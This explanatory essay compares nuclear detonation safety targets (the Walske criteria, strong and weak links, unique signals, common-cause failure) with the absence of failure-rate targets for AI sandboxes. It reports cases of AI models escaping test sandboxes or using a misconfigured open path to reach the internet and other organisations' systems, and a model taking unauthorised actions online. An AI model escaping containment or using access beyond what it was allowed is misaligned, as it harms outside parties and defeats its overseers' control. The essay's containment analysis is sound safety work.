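# Failure-probability targets in nuclear detonation safety and the missing failure rate for AI sandboxes

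## What do a nuclear safety target and a sandbox each promise?

Nuclear detonation safety is the branch of weapons engineering that tries to prevent nuclear explosions that no one ordered. It does not cover preventing theft of weapons or the scattering of their plutonium. In the United States, the Walske criteria, which date from 1968, limit the chance of an accidental detonation to one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in ordinary conditions and one in a million in an accident.

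In computing, a sandbox is a restricted environment meant to keep whatever runs inside it from affecting anything outside. Companies and institutes that build or test AI models run them in sandboxes, and several of those sandboxes failed in 2026. Their designers list controls but have no target failure probability like the one used in nuclear detonation safety.

METR's *Isolation Levels*, a documentation page for the system the nonprofit uses to test AI models, describes two settings. In the stricter one, programs run without special privileges, a hardened layer keeps them away from the core of the host machine's operating system, and they can reach only the internet addresses the experimenters have allowed. If the system cannot apply one of these controls, it does not start the test. An engineer could check every control and still not know how often something would get past them. A warhead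 designer, by contrast, is given a target failure probability and has to find hardware that meets it and an argument showing that it does.

### Always and never

A modern warhead contains a core of nuclear material, the pit, inside a shell of high explosive. The explosive must go off all around the shell at practically the same instant to squeeze the pit evenly. Otherwise the implosion fails and the yield is partial at best, as Crawford (2023) explains in a newsletter. An accident can therefore happen in two ways. A bullet or a crash can set off the explosive at a single point. The lopsided blast then wrecks the weapon, and the designer has to show that it produces almost no nuclear yield. Alternatively, the firing system can set off the explosive all around the shell, as designed, when nobody intended it to.

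*One in a Million, Given the Accident*, by Weaver, an engineer at the weapons laboratory Sandia, describes how a nuclear weapon's firing system could be triggered by accident. Many older weapons had a ready/safe switch that a small motor turned when it received 28 volts from the aircraft. Only the crew was supposed to send this voltage, but in a crash, loose or shorted wires could supply it and then energise the firing circuit as well. A bored crew member could also bump the control. Designers also used sensors that waited for the acceleration or air pressure of a real bombing run, but a bomb that falls out of a broken aircraft falls in much the same way as one that the crew drops on purpose.

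Early nuclear weapons used the simplest protection, which was to keep the nuclear material out of the weapon until shortly before use. In the late 1950s the United States moved to designs with the nuclear core, or pit, sealed inside, which needed less maintenance and could be readied for use faster. Governments want nuclear weapons to be ready as well as safe. *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the Department of Defense's handbook on nuclear matters, says a weapon must "always detonate on an intended target when authorized by the President" and never in any other circumstances.

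Weaver, following the political scientist Peter Feaver, calls this the always/never problem. The two demands conflict because anything that blocks an accidental signal may also block the real one and make the weapon a dud. The US Army resisted an extra sensing switch on missile warheads in the late 1950s for this reason.

Analysts score a nuclear weapon's reliability from 0 to 1, and the requirement is often 0.9 or above, according to *Safe, Secure, Reliable Nuclear Weapons*, from the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI). So the military may tolerate about one dud in ten attempted uses, but not one accidental detonation in a million accidents. The comparison is loose because one figure counts attempted uses and the other counts accidents, but the safety requirement is clearly much stricter.

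The Department of Defense treats safety as a separate discipline from reliability, one concerned with how things fail. In a normal environment, meaning the expected conditions of storage, transport and operation, a weapon must be safe and must still work. In an abnormal environment, such as a fire, a crash or a lightning strike, it only has to be safe. Designers may therefore let an accident ruin the weapon, as long as it fails harmlessly.

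### Agents and the layers around them

A language model by itself only produces text. An AI agent is a model that other software has connected to tools, so that it can run programs, change files or use websites over a series of steps without a person approving each one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, defines agents as systems that can act in the world with limited human oversight, and says this makes it harder for people to intervene before a failure does harm.

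*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 30 prominent agents. To be included, a system had to work with little supervision, break a broad goal into steps, change its surroundings through tools, and handle vague instructions and new tasks. A developer cannot specify in advance which commands such a system will issue. Even so, only nine of the 30 had a documented sandbox or virtual machine.

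A sandbox usually contains the agent's commands, not the model. *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a set-up in which the test software runs outside the sandbox and executes each command the model requests inside it. When AISI released the toolkit in 2025, it worried mainly that agents would damage infrastructure by accident, but it was also running more and more tests of agents' ability to escape. Gold reported for CNN in *What went wrong* that companies often remove a model's safety guardrails for testing, to see everything it can do, so the sandbox matters most when the other safeguards are off.

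The container is the lightest common layer. It gives a program its own files and its own view of the machine, but it shares the host's kernel, the core of the operating system, with everything else on the host. This is dangerous because, as METR explains in its glossary, code that takes over a kernel controls everything that runs on it. A virtual machine imitates a whole computer, including the kernel, and separate software called a hypervisor isolates it from the host. An agent that took over this kernel would control only the virtual machine, unless it also found a way through the hypervisor. UK AISI offers virtual machines for its high-risk tests.

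Network restrictions govern which other machines the agent's commands can reach. The permitted access ranges from none, through a short list of approved addresses, to the whole internet. Full disconnection removes the link itself, so there is no access rule to get wrong, but it is inconvenient. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Gold that stricter sandboxing might mean flying engineers to a data centre to plug in on site.

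Sandbox designers thus have a milder always/never problem, since an agent that can reach nothing can do little useful work. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company disabled internet access for some tasks but let the sandboxes reach an internal service from which models could install software. The layer that failed at OpenAI in July 2026 was the network layer. METR has to run tests that need a graphics processor in an ordinary container, because none of the hardened alternatives supports one.

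### Escapes and open paths

A containment failure is any case in which a model reaches systems outside its sandbox. An escape is narrower: the model defeated a boundary that was in place. The distinction comes from real cases. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment through a flaw nobody had known about. Nine days later, in Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company reported that its own models had reached the internet "via an open path". A misconfiguration had left the test machines online, although the instructions told the models that they had no internet access. (Anthropic later found a fourth incident.)

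Both companies' models went on to enter other organisations' real systems, so the victims had little reason to care whether a model had escaped or used an open path. The distinction matters for estimating a rate because the chance of an escape depends on the strength of the boundary relative to the model's skill, while the chance of an open path depends on the people who set up the machines. A mediocre model can use an open path as well as a brilliant one can. A single pooled rate would hide which kind of failure was getting worse, and a rate for escapes alone would leave out Anthropic's incidents.

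Some misconduct belongs in neither count. METR tells its users, "Isolation bounds where the agent can go, not what it does." Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a test by the UK institute in which a Claude model took unauthorised actions on the live internet. The testers had deliberately given it internet access, so no boundary failed, however badly the model behaved.

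### What a failure rate has to state

To interpret and use a failure rate, a reader needs to know the event counted, the exposure unit (such as per weapon lifetime, per accident or per year), the conditions assumed, and the confidence that the evidence supports.

Suppose a developer announces that its sandbox has a failure probability of one in a million, but doesn't say whether that is per command, per evaluation run (one attempt by a model at one test task), or per year for all its sandboxes together. Suppose also that it carries out 100,000 runs a year and that the model issues 500 commands in each. This number of runs is realistic, since Anthropic reviewed 141,006 for its July report. The developer should expect 50 failures a year if the figure is per command, one every ten years if it is per run, and one every million years if it is per year. The highest and lowest of these rates differ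 by a factor of 50 million.

A failure rate per evaluation run still needs a defined event and stated conditions. If only escapes count as failures, a year of misconfigured machines will not change the rate unless a model escapes. The rate also depends on which model was inside, whether it was trying to get out, and whether the engineers had patched the known flaws, so a rate measured on last year's model may be of very little use in predicting this year's. Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026) make the general point in *AI Sandboxes* that what a bounded experiment shows depends on its boundary, and that it supports a claim about deployment only through explicit assumptions.

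On confidence, suppose the developer's evidence is one year of 100,000 independent runs without a failure. If the true failure rate is one in a million per run, the chance of a year without failures is about 90%. If the rate is ten times higher, the chance is still about 37%. The record is good evidence against a rate of one in a thousand, but it does little to distinguish one in a million from one in a hundred thousand.

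Nuclear planners had to resolve the same confusion. Weaver writes that by the late 1960s, some agencies calculated the chance of a nuclear yield assuming an accident had happened, while others included the chance of the accident itself. It was unclear whether a figure applied to one weapon or all of them, or to a year or a lifetime, so people could not agree on whether a design met its requirement.

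*A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety* (Donnell, 2011) reproduces the current wording, which closes most of those gaps. For accidents, the probability limit applies to each credible accident or exposure to an abnormal environment, given that the weapon has not yet received the signals that enable it. For safety purposes, the Department of Defense defines a nuclear detonation as a nuclear release of energy greater than that of four pounds of TNT. However, the requirement itself does not specify how confident a designer must be that the probability is below the limit.

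### Given that something has already gone wrong

The accident limit is a conditional probability, the chance of one thing given that another has happened. The usual notation is a vertical bar, read as "given":

P(accident and detonation) = P(accident) × P(detonation | accident)

The limit applies only to P(detonation | accident). Better aircraft maintenance does nothing to help a weapon meet it, and a run of crashes does not breach it. Donnell counts 32 US nuclear weapon accidents in a little over sixty years. If each had involved one weapon that exactly met the one-in-a-million limit, the chance of at least one detonation among them would have been about one in 31,000. With 320 accidents it would have been about one in 3,100, and every weapon would still have complied. (This is arithmetic and not history, since many of the weapons predated the limit and some accidents involved several at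 once.)

The same calculation applies to layered sandboxes. UK AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* introduced a test in which each container sits inside a hardened virtual machine, which still confines an agent that escapes the container. The chance that the agent reaches real infrastructure is the chance that it escapes the container, multiplied by the chance that it escapes the virtual machine given that it has escaped the container. With invented values of 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, the result is 1 in 100,000.

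The invented one in a thousand has to be the probability that an agent gets through the virtual machine given that it has already escaped the container. Such an agent has shown some skill, so its chances against the virtual machine are probably better than the average agent's. One mistake might also open both layers, which engineers call a common-cause failure. In that case, an agent that escapes the container is almost certain to get through the virtual machine too, and the extra layer adds almost no protection. The test results are also conditional, because UK AISI told the models to break out. Its success rates measure how often models escape when they try, not how often they try unprompted.

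Some sandbox designers already assume a failure and ask what protection remains, much as weapons engineers do for a crash, but they don't attach a probability to the answer. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026), a design from Imperial College London and Microsoft, assumes that the agent has taken over its entire virtual machine, including the kernel. A second virtual machine, which the processor's hardware keeps separate, handles every file and network request, so the rules on those requests should still hold. This guarantee lasts only while the hardware, the firmware and the second virtual machine remain uncompromised. It excludes physical attacks and does not rule out every covert channel. *Airlock* presents these limits as assumptions and exclusions, whereas a warhead designer would have to account for them within a failure probability below one in a million.

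## What do the nuclear targets require, and where did they come from?

American nuclear weapons needed no failure-probability target as long as their nuclear material stayed outside the weapon until shortly before use. *Nuclear Weapon Safety* (1961), a classified review by Sandia Corporation, one of the weapons laboratories, describes peacetime safety in those years as essentially guaranteed.

Sealed pits ended that guarantee. The Sandia engineer Wolfgang (2012) notes in *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme* that they suited missiles, since nobody can put a capsule of nuclear material into a warhead in mid-flight. They arrived as faster enemy delivery systems were cutting warning time, so the military kept a large share of its weapons ready for use within minutes. A complete weapon now sat in a bomber or on a launcher, and its safety depended on switches and on how its explosive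 behaved in a crash.

### Rates borrowed from floods and earthquakes

In 1955 the US Army's Office of Special Weapons Development tried to estimate how many accidental nuclear explosions the country could tolerate. Its analysts took the major American disasters of the previous fifty years, converted each into the nuclear yield that would have killed as many people or destroyed as much property, and plotted how often disasters of each size had happened. They reasoned that because the country had survived these disasters, it could survive nuclear accidents at a similar rate. Their figures are preserved in the Armed Forces Special Weapons Project's *Acceptable Premature Probabilities for Nuclear Weapons* (1957), a secret study that built on them.

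The peacetime limits ran from 1 in 100,000 per year for weapons above 10 megatons to 1 in 20 per year for weapons below one kiloton (the energy of a thousand tons of TNT). Each limit covered all the weapons in its yield range together. Weaver gives two of the six limits, 1 in 100,000 for hydrogen bombs and 1 in 125 for atomic bombs. The cryptographer Hellman, in *Comments on and Analysis of 1957 Sandia Report*, traces the second to the limit for weapons of one to ten kilotons. At 1 in 125 per year, the Army was prepared to accept about an 8% chance of at least one such explosion in ten years.

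Hellman also reconstructed how the permitted rate falls as yield rises. The radius of destruction grows with the cube root of the yield, so the area destroyed grows with the two-thirds power, and a weapon with ten times the yield destroys about 4.6 times the area. Dividing the permitted rate by 4.6 for each tenfold increase in yield comes close to the Army's figures.

The 1957 study turned these national rates into requirements for a single weapon with a simple formula:

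p = A × L / N

Here p is the permitted probability per weapon over its life, A is the number of accidents allowed per year in that yield range, L is the weapon's life in years and N is the number of such weapons. For the ten-year life that the study assumed and a hypothetical stock of 1,000 weapons above 10 megatons, p is 0.00001 × 10 / 1,000, or one in ten million, and doubling the stock would halve p.

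The study also recommended a goal of one in ten million per weapon lifetime for all weapons. The goal covered every cause, including human error, handling accidents and sabotage. Looser limits applied if meeting it would make a weapon militarily unusable. In that case, a weapon in storage still had to meet one in ten million unless its yield was below a kiloton. A weapon loaded on an aircraft or waiting on a launcher had to meet only 1 in 50,000, or 1 in 10,000 if its yield was under ten kilotons.

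Weaver reports that, for weapons loaded on aircraft, the study's probabilities came to a one-in-five chance per decade of a hydrogen bomb going off and a certainty for an atomic bomb. The study's own tables give similar numbers, but for different weapons. They use wartime rates, which are about ten times looser than the peacetime ones, and assume that a tenth of the stockpile is on aircraft or launchers. On that basis, the tables give a one-in-five chance for weapons of 10 to 100 kilotons, a near-certainty for those below one kiloton, and a chance of 1% or less for megaton weapons. The study's author thought the results for the smallest weapons were too high and tightened their limits. All these figures were risks proposed as tolerable, not estimates of how safe the weapons were.

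### Goldsboro, Palomares and Thule

Sandia Corporation counted 22 accidents involving war-ready weapons between 1950 and September 1961. In one of the last, on 24 January 1961, a B-52 broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and its two bombs fell out. According to Sandia's table, one bomb came down by parachute and survived, the other fell free and broke apart, and neither detonated.

Eight years later Parker Jones, an engineer at Sandia, looked again at the bomb with the parachute. According to Weaver, Jones found that the break-up and the fall had damaged or activated three of its four safety mechanisms. A single low-voltage ready/safe switch, still set to "safe", had kept the firing signal from the explosive. Jones also knew of flights on which shorted wires or human error had enabled the same kind of switch. A tally of accidents without a detonation doesn't include how many safeguards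 were left in each one.

In January 1966 a B-52 collided with its refuelling tanker near Palomares, Spain. The conventional explosive in two of its four bombs went off on impact and scattered plutonium, and the United States shipped home about 1,400 tons of contaminated soil and vegetation. In January 1968 another B-52 crashed near Thule in Greenland, where fire destroyed its four bombs and contaminated the sea ice. The next day the United States cancelled its airborne alert, which had kept armed bombers in the air around the clock.

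Wolfgang presents the numerical limits of 1968 as a response to Palomares and Thule. On 14 March 1968, less than eight weeks after Thule, Carl Walske signed the letter that set the limits. *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens, 2001) dates the work on quantitative requirements to 1967 and 1968. These dates are consistent with Palomares having prompted the work, but Thule can hardly have done so, though it may have sped up the letter. Stevens was an insider who ran Sandia's nuclear safety department from 1968.

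### The wording of 1968

The confusion over units that Weaver describes was a decade old. The Armed Forces Special Weapons Project had surveyed the safety requirements that the services wrote for new weapons in 1956 and early 1957, and found figures that varied without explanation. One proposal allowed a 1 in 50,000 chance of detonation without the proper signals, but specified neither a period nor a number of weapons. Another allowed 1 in 200,000 during storage and handling, excluding human error and fire. It set a separate limit of one in a million for fire, the earliest version in these documents of the accident limit that Walske later adopted.

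The risk that a "1 in 50,000" target allows depends on what the probability covers. For a stockpile of 5,000 weapons kept for thirty years, a target for the whole stockpile over its lifetime allows a 1 in 50,000 chance of any detonation. If the target is per weapon lifetime, the chance of any detonation is about 10%. If it is per weapon per year, the expected number of detonations is three. And if the figure includes the chance of the accident, and one weapon in a thousand has an accident, then a weapon that detonates in one of every fifty accidents would meet the target.

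Walske chaired the Military Liaison Committee, which represented the Pentagon to the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that built the weapons. Wolfgang reproduces the letter, whose clauses close these gaps one by one.

The limits apply to a premature nuclear detonation "due to bomb (warhead) component malfunctions", which is much narrower than the "all causes" of 1957. Sandia Corporation had sorted the hazards into four groups: equipment that fails spontaneously, equipment that fails because of its surroundings, accidental human actions, and deliberate unauthorised ones. Walske's phrase covers both kinds of equipment failure but neither kind of human action. The omission is large if human error contributed about ten times as much risk as random component failure, but that ratio, from the 1957 study, was little more than an educated guess.

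The weapon must also be receiving no input signals except specified ones, such as those for monitoring. The designer is therefore responsible for what the weapon does when nobody has told it to arm, but not for a crew that sends the real command by mistake. Designers also take responsibility for stray voltage, such as from a wrecked aircraft, and guard against it with strong links, which are switches that pass arming energy only after one specific signal pattern. Read literally, the clause might exclude detonations caused by stray voltage, but the accident limit would then cover very little.

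The strict limits apply only "prior to receipt of prearm signal." This signal is an early step required before the weapon can finish arming. For a bomb it is a command from the aircraft, while for a missile warhead the letter equates it with launch, which the warhead senses as acceleration. By then somebody has decided to use the weapon, and its safeguards have begun to open on purpose.

The environments come from the weapon's stockpile-to-target sequence, a document that describes the normal and abnormal conditions a weapon may meet between storage and its target. The limits apply only to the conditions in that document, and its writers can miss some. In December 1964, a B-58 bomber carrying five weapons had a runway accident in icy conditions at Bunker Hill air base in Indiana and caught fire. The weapons went through intense cold and then intense heat, and Wolfgang notes that their designers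 had not anticipated this combination. Slides from Sandia National Laboratories list the accident with Goldsboro, Palomares and Thule as one of four that led to change.

Each limit also specifies a unit of exposure. The normal limit applies to one weapon over its lifetime. The accident limit applies to each exposure or accident, so it does not include the probability that the accident happens.

### One-point safety and the current rules

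Walske separately required that, if the explosive detonates at any single point, the chance of a nuclear yield be no more than one in a million. The current version of this rule uses the four-pound TNT threshold and requires the nuclear design itself to provide the safety, without a safing device. In 1961 some weapons still relied on a mechanical device for this protection, and Sandia Corporation warned that if the device operated too early, an ordinary crash could produce an unacceptable yield.

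The rule assumes that the explosive has already detonated, just as the accident limit assumes that the accident has already happened. At Palomares, the explosive in two bombs detonated, and neither bomb produced a nuclear yield. This offers only limited reassurance, because even if each bomb had a one-in-ten chance of a yield, there would have been an 81% chance that neither produced one.

The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014, last amended in 2021) keeps Walske's structure and adds looser limits for weapons on their way to use.

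| Situation | Limit | Counted per |
|---|---|---|
| Normal environment, before the pre-arm signal (bombs) or launch (warheads) | 1 in 10^9 | weapon lifetime |
| Abnormal environment, before the same point | 1 in 10^6 | exposure or accident |
| Warhead after launch, before the final arming signal | 1 in 10^4 | not stated; presumably a launch |
| Bomb after the pre-arm signal, if the detonation would endanger the aircraft | 1 in 10^3 | not stated; presumably a mission |
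| Explosive detonates at one point | 1 in 10^6 | such a detonation |

For a bomb in normal conditions, the permitted probability rises a millionfold, to 1 in 1,000, once the bomb receives the pre-arm signal. That figure is also the oldest in the table. Several requirements from the 1950s already allowed a 1 in 1,000 chance of a detonation that would endanger the launching aircraft.

The department writes these limits into the requirements for each weapon, and the Department of Energy, which now designs and builds the weapons, has to meet them. Broader policy contains no figures. The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024) sets four standards, each beginning with the word "prevent", and leaves the detailed procedures to the manual. Its glossary defines "prevent" as minimising the possibility of an event, without absolute assurance that it will not occur.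 The Department of Energy's archived order, *Nuclear Explosive and Weapon Surety Program* (2009), was likewise meant to prevent unintended detonation and deliberate unauthorised use, and left the details to separate directives.

### Plutonium and deliberate acts

The accidents at Palomares and Thule scattered plutonium but produced no nuclear yield. A weapon that scattered plutonium in the same way today could still meet every limit in the table. Wolfgang says the criteria are meant to prevent violent explosions of the conventional explosive as well as nuclear ones, but their text limits only nuclear detonation.

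Stevens tried to fill this gap soon after the letter. One idea at Sandia was a weapon that would destroy itself with its own explosive in a severe accident, or if someone tried to bypass its controls. This would make it useless as a nuclear weapon but would spread plutonium. Stevens asked a small task group what risk of dispersal the public might accept in exchange. The group concluded that any numerical goal would have to be too demanding for weapon designers to accept. It had even more trouble with deliberate unauthorised acts, and the work stopped.

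The numerical criteria have never covered deliberate acts. The Defense Department has a separate standard for those, which calls for measures to prevent deliberate arming, launch or release without proper authority but sets no probability. The one-in-a-billion limit therefore does not apply to the total chance that a weapon will explode when it should not, though people easily read it that way.

### Adding up the stockpile

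If 5,000 warheads each exactly meet the limit for normal environments, the chance that any of them detonates during its lifetime is at most

5,000 × 10^-9 = 5 × 10^-6

or five in a million. Over thirty years that is about one in six million per year. The Army's strictest limit in 1955, one in 100,000 per year, was sixty times looser, although it also had to cover accidents and human error.

Accidents account for more of the permitted risk than normal conditions do. For thirty accidents, each involving one weapon at the limit, the total is three in 100,000, which is six times the figure for all 5,000 warheads in normal conditions. A crash like the one at Palomares exposes four weapons at once, so on the natural reading of "per warhead exposure", the permitted risk for that one crash is up to four in a million.

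These sums are upper limits on the chance of at least one detonation, even if the weapons do not fail independently. But they depend on the probability assumed for each weapon, which a common cause of failure can raise. If one design error raised the true probability from one in a billion to one in a million for every weapon, the total for normal conditions would rise from five in a million to one in 200.

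Walske's limits apply to the risk from each weapon, so the national total can grow with the number of weapons and accidents. The disaster-based method of the 1950s started with a national total and worked down to the single weapon. Stevens recalls that a colleague, Tom Brumleve, wanted to return to a similar method, in which the government would set a national level of risk and divide it among deployed weapons, nuclear tests and the peaceful use of nuclear explosions. The later Defense Department criteria still set limits for each weapon.

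### Did the public ever accept these risks?

The 1957 study called its own figures debatable. It said that people treat earthquakes and floods as tragic but unavoidable, but would probably blame the military and the scientists for a nuclear accident. The comparison with disasters ignored this reaction and the possibility, raised elsewhere in the study, that commanders might mistake an accident for an attack and retaliate.

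Hellman does not endorse the premise that it is acceptable for nuclear accidents to kill as many Americans as natural disasters do, and also doubts the calculation. Natural disasters kill roughly 500 Americans a year. For a rate of 1 in 100,000 per year to match that toll, a single explosion above 10 megatons would have to kill 50 million people, about a third of the population at the time. Hellman calls this figure ridiculously high and suspects sloppy work. There may be a kinder explanation, because according to the study, the actual disaster rate corresponds to the wartime limits, which are about ten times looser than the peacetime ones. The implied toll would then be 5 million, which is at least conceivable for the largest weapons over a big city.

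The Walske limits do well on the Army's own test. If an accidental explosion would kill a million people, the 5,000 warheads and thirty accidents above give an expected 35 deaths over thirty years, compared with about 15,000 from natural disasters. The limits should be strict enough for someone who thinks that only expected deaths matter, provided that weapons really meet them and that the excluded causes add little risk. This comparison will not satisfy anyone who thinks that a government owes its citizens more protection from its own weapons than from natural disasters, or who fears that one explosion could start a war.

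The public had no chance to take either side. The 1957 study stayed secret until the journalist Eric Schlosser obtained it under the Freedom of Information Act for his 2013 book, and Walske's letter was also classified at first. Weaver notes that military spokesmen were meanwhile telling newspapers that an accidental nuclear explosion was essentially impossible. When the Army announced sites for anti-missile weapons in the late 1960s, university groups near Chicago and Boston raised strong safety questions that its officers had not expected, and plutonium became the main worry. Neither Weaver nor Wolfgang reports that one in a million or one in a billion was derived from a level of harm the public had agreed to bear.

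The weapons laboratories had objected to numerical requirements on other grounds. In 1959 the heads of Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia wrote to the Atomic Energy Commission about their reliability target of 0.995. They argued that it was senseless to make the figure a requirement because they could never afford enough tests to prove that a weapon had reached it, and that the same was true of safety figures. They proposed a design goal instead, with engineers using the best available calculations to judge whether a weapon met it. Nine years later Walske wrote that the probabilities "shall not exceed" one in a billion and one in a million.

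## How can one in a million be shown without a million tests?

Weaver reports that Sandia's nuclear safety engineers found too few weapons in accidents to draw any statistical conclusion about whether weapons met Walske's limits. Even the later count of 32 accidents would have been too small to help much. If a weapon detonated in 9% of accidents, a run of 32 without a detonation would still occur about one time in twenty. The record is therefore weak evidence against any rate below 9%, which is 90,000 times the accident limit.

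Testing runs into similar arithmetic. A device that fails with probability p gets through n independent tests without a failure with probability

(1 − p)^n

A device that fails once in 1,000 times has about an even chance of passing 700 tests without a failure. In *Modern U.S. Nuclear Weapon System Safety Design Process*, a set of Sandia slides, Brewer (2018) likewise states that about 700 tests without a failure yield 50% confidence that one safety subsystem meets a limit of 1 in 1,000, and only for one particular set of conditions. Reaching 95% confidence would take about 3,000 tests. For a limit of one in a million, 50% confidence would take about 693,000 tests and 95% confidence about three million. Wolfgang notes that such a programme would use up far more parts than anyone would ever build for the weapons themselves.

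The range of accident conditions is a worse problem than the number of parts. Fire, crushing, shock and stray electricity can all occur in one accident, at once or in the worst possible order. Donnell argues that no number of destructive tests could cover every combination, and that many of the facilities needed do not exist.

### The burned boards

Early designers had relied on assumptions about how a damaged weapon would behave, such as that soldered joints would come apart in an accident and that a short circuit to ground would turn the weapon into a dud. Donnell says that these assumptions had no technical basis, and that some short circuits could spread and make the situation more dangerous.

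According to Weaver, the results of their first experiments shocked even Sandia's engineers. Circuit boards melted and made new connections. Wires from opposite sides of the warhead could touch, and an impact or a stray signal could force a switch closed. The engineers collected the damaged hardware in a "burned board room", where they showed it to Sandia's managers and visiting defence officials.

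Nobody could put a believable failure probability on an ordinary circuit board in a fire, and a weapon contains a great deal of ordinary wiring. The engineers looked for a design in which most of that wiring would not affect safety, so that they would not have to analyse all of it. Sandia Laboratories' *Approaches for Achieving Nuclear Weapon Electrical System Safety in Abnormal Environments* (1972) proposed to make a few critical parts respond predictably and to reduce the share of the weapon on which safety depended. This would also reduce the need to define each accident precisely. The approach became known as Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety (ENDS). Its original principles were isolation, incompatibility and inoperability, and Sandia's engineers later added independence.

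### Isolation

The designers enclose the parts essential to detonation, such as the detonators and the circuits that fire them, in a metal barrier. The space inside is called the exclusion region because the barrier keeps out electrical energy from external sources, including lightning and broken aircraft wiring. The real arming signals must still get through, so the barrier has a few small openings, each with a strong link across it.

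The burned boards are now much less of a threat, because the weapon stays safe as long as the barrier and the strong links hold, even if everything outside the barrier melts and short-circuits in ways nobody predicted. The engineers only have to understand these few parts, though they have to understand them very well.

### The unique signal

A strong link must open only for the crew. A simple voltage was enough to turn the old ready/safe switches, but a strong link responds only to a particular pattern, called the unique signal. *The Unique Signal Concept for Detonation Safety in Nuclear Weapons* (Mueller, Spray and Cooper, 1992) describes this signal as a sequence of two types of event, A and B, such as long and short electrical pulses. Each correct event moves the mechanism forward one step, and the first wrong one locks it in the safe position. The pattern is typically cut into steel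 teeth inside the switch. It is usually unclassified, which makes sense because the device is meant to prevent accidents, not sabotage.

Suppose that the pattern has 24 events and that a damaged circuit produces As and Bs like a fair coin. The chance that it produces the right sequence is then

(1/2)^24 ≈ 1 in 17 million

But the designer can't assume that each type of event is equally likely in a damaged circuit. As Mueller and colleagues write, "unknown and unknowable in no way implies random." The layout of a cable or a circuit board can favour one type of event, and the designer doesn't know which.

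They show how much this matters with a badly chosen pattern of 23 As followed by one B. If the accident happens to produce As 23 times out of 24, the chance of a match is

(23/24)^23 × (1/24) ≈ 0.016

or about one in 64. The calculated risk has risen by a factor of more than 250,000, although the switch is the same and the pattern is just as long.

The remedy is to choose a pattern that gets harder to match as the accident becomes more biased. If the pattern has twelve As and twelve Bs, the chance of a match is p^12 × (1 − p)^12, where p is the probability of an A. This chance is highest when p is one half, so the fair coin is now the worst case. A circuit that produced As 90% of the time would match the pattern about once in 3.5 trillion tries.

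Besides using equal numbers of A and B events, Mueller and colleagues balance the pairs, so that AA, AB, BA and BB occur about equally often. Without this rule, the pattern could alternate, and a loose live wire swinging between two contacts could match it every time. A source whose next event depends only on the last one has, at worst, a roughly one in eight million chance of producing their example of a well-balanced pattern. Their further rules against long runs, repeated strings and symmetry come as much from engineering experience as from mathematics. They also warn that the calculated probability is not an absolute measure, since a real accident might have regularities that the model leaves out.

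All of this assumes that an accident would have to produce each correct event separately. If a computer in the weapon stored the whole pattern, one fault might send all 24 events at once, and the probability would no longer be so low. Designers therefore keep the pattern out of the weapon until the crew deliberately arms it. *Dependence effects in unique signal transmission* (1988), a Sandia report, models this dependence mathematically and suggests handling each event separately at the highest level of the communication system. An early idea in the 1972 paper was a knob in the aircraft that wound up a spring, which would unwind and generate the pulses when the crew member let go. A crash is much less likely to wind up and release a knob than to short two wires together.

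### The thermal race

No barrier can survive every fire. Wolfgang writes that in a fuel fire the strong links will eventually fail, and that the protection they provide then falls from a known level to an unknown one. The same fire can make both strong links fail, so it is a common cause of failure.

The weak link is a part that the weapon needs to detonate, such as a capacitor. Designers build it to fail in a fire at a temperature well below the one at which the barriers and strong links fail. If the weak link fails first, the strong links can melt without any risk of a detonation through the firing circuit. If a strong link fails first, stray electricity may reach a weapon that still works. Wolfgang compares this "thermal race" to one between an ice cream bar and a steel lock.

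The failure has to be permanent, because a part that recovered when it cooled would leave a working weapon behind a ruined barrier, perhaps near live wires or rescue workers.

Even with a low melting point, a weak link may not fail before the strong link. If a fire burns on one side of the weapon, a strong link on the hot side could fail while a weak link on the cool side still works. *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990), a House Armed Services Committee report by a panel under the physicist Sidney Drell, describes an arrangement that puts the strong and weak links in the same environment so that they heat up together. In an accident without heat, such as a power line falling on an undamaged warhead, a thermal weak link offers no protection, and the strong links must provide all of it. Designers can add other weak links that fail under crushing or impact.

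### Multiplying the failures

Suppose that two strong links stand between the arming energy and the detonators, so that both must fail before the energy can get through. The chance of this is

P(both fail) = P(first fails) × P(second fails | first fails)

If the two failures are independent, the failure of the first link does not change the chance that the second fails, and the last term is simply the second link's own failure probability. Two links that each fail once in 1,000 times then give

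10^-3 × 10^-3 = 10^-6

which is the accident limit. A third subsystem at 1 in 1,000 brings the product to 10^-9, the limit for normal environments.

In *Nuclear Warhead Safety*, an extract from the panel's report, Drell, Foster and Townes (1990) accept 1 in 1,000 for a single strong link, writing that detailed analyses and tests support it over a very broad range of accidents. Wolfgang's diagrams show that the third subsystem is an ordinary internal safety switch, which in normal conditions adds a factor of 1,000 to the protection of the two strong links. Designers don't count this switch for accidents because they assume an accident may destroy it.

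Engineers avoid a million tests by testing two independent subsystems separately. If 700 tests without a failure are enough for one subsystem, two subsystems need 1,400, while a single device that has to reach one in a million on its own needs 693,000. This reduces the number of tests about 500-fold, but the reduction depends entirely on the subsystems failing independently.

The product is also conservative in one respect, because it assumes that suitable energy is present outside the barrier. In many accidents there will be none, and the weapon would stay safe even if both links failed.

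### What a few shared failures do

A simple formula shows what happens when the links are not quite independent. Let Q be the probability that one link fails, and let β be the fraction of its failures that come from a cause which also defeats the other link. The pair can then fail through a shared cause, or through two separate failures that happen to coincide:

P(both fail) ≈ βQ + [(1 − β)Q]^2

With Q = 10^-3 and β = 1%, the shared part is 10^-5 and the separate part is about 10^-6. The total is about 1.1 × 10^-5, eleven times the limit, even though each link is as reliable as before and 99% of its failures are still independent.

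| Share of failures in common | Chance that both links fail | Multiple of the accident limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10^-6 | 1 |
| 0.1% | 2.0 × 10^-6 | 2 |
| 1% | 1.1 × 10^-5 | 11 |
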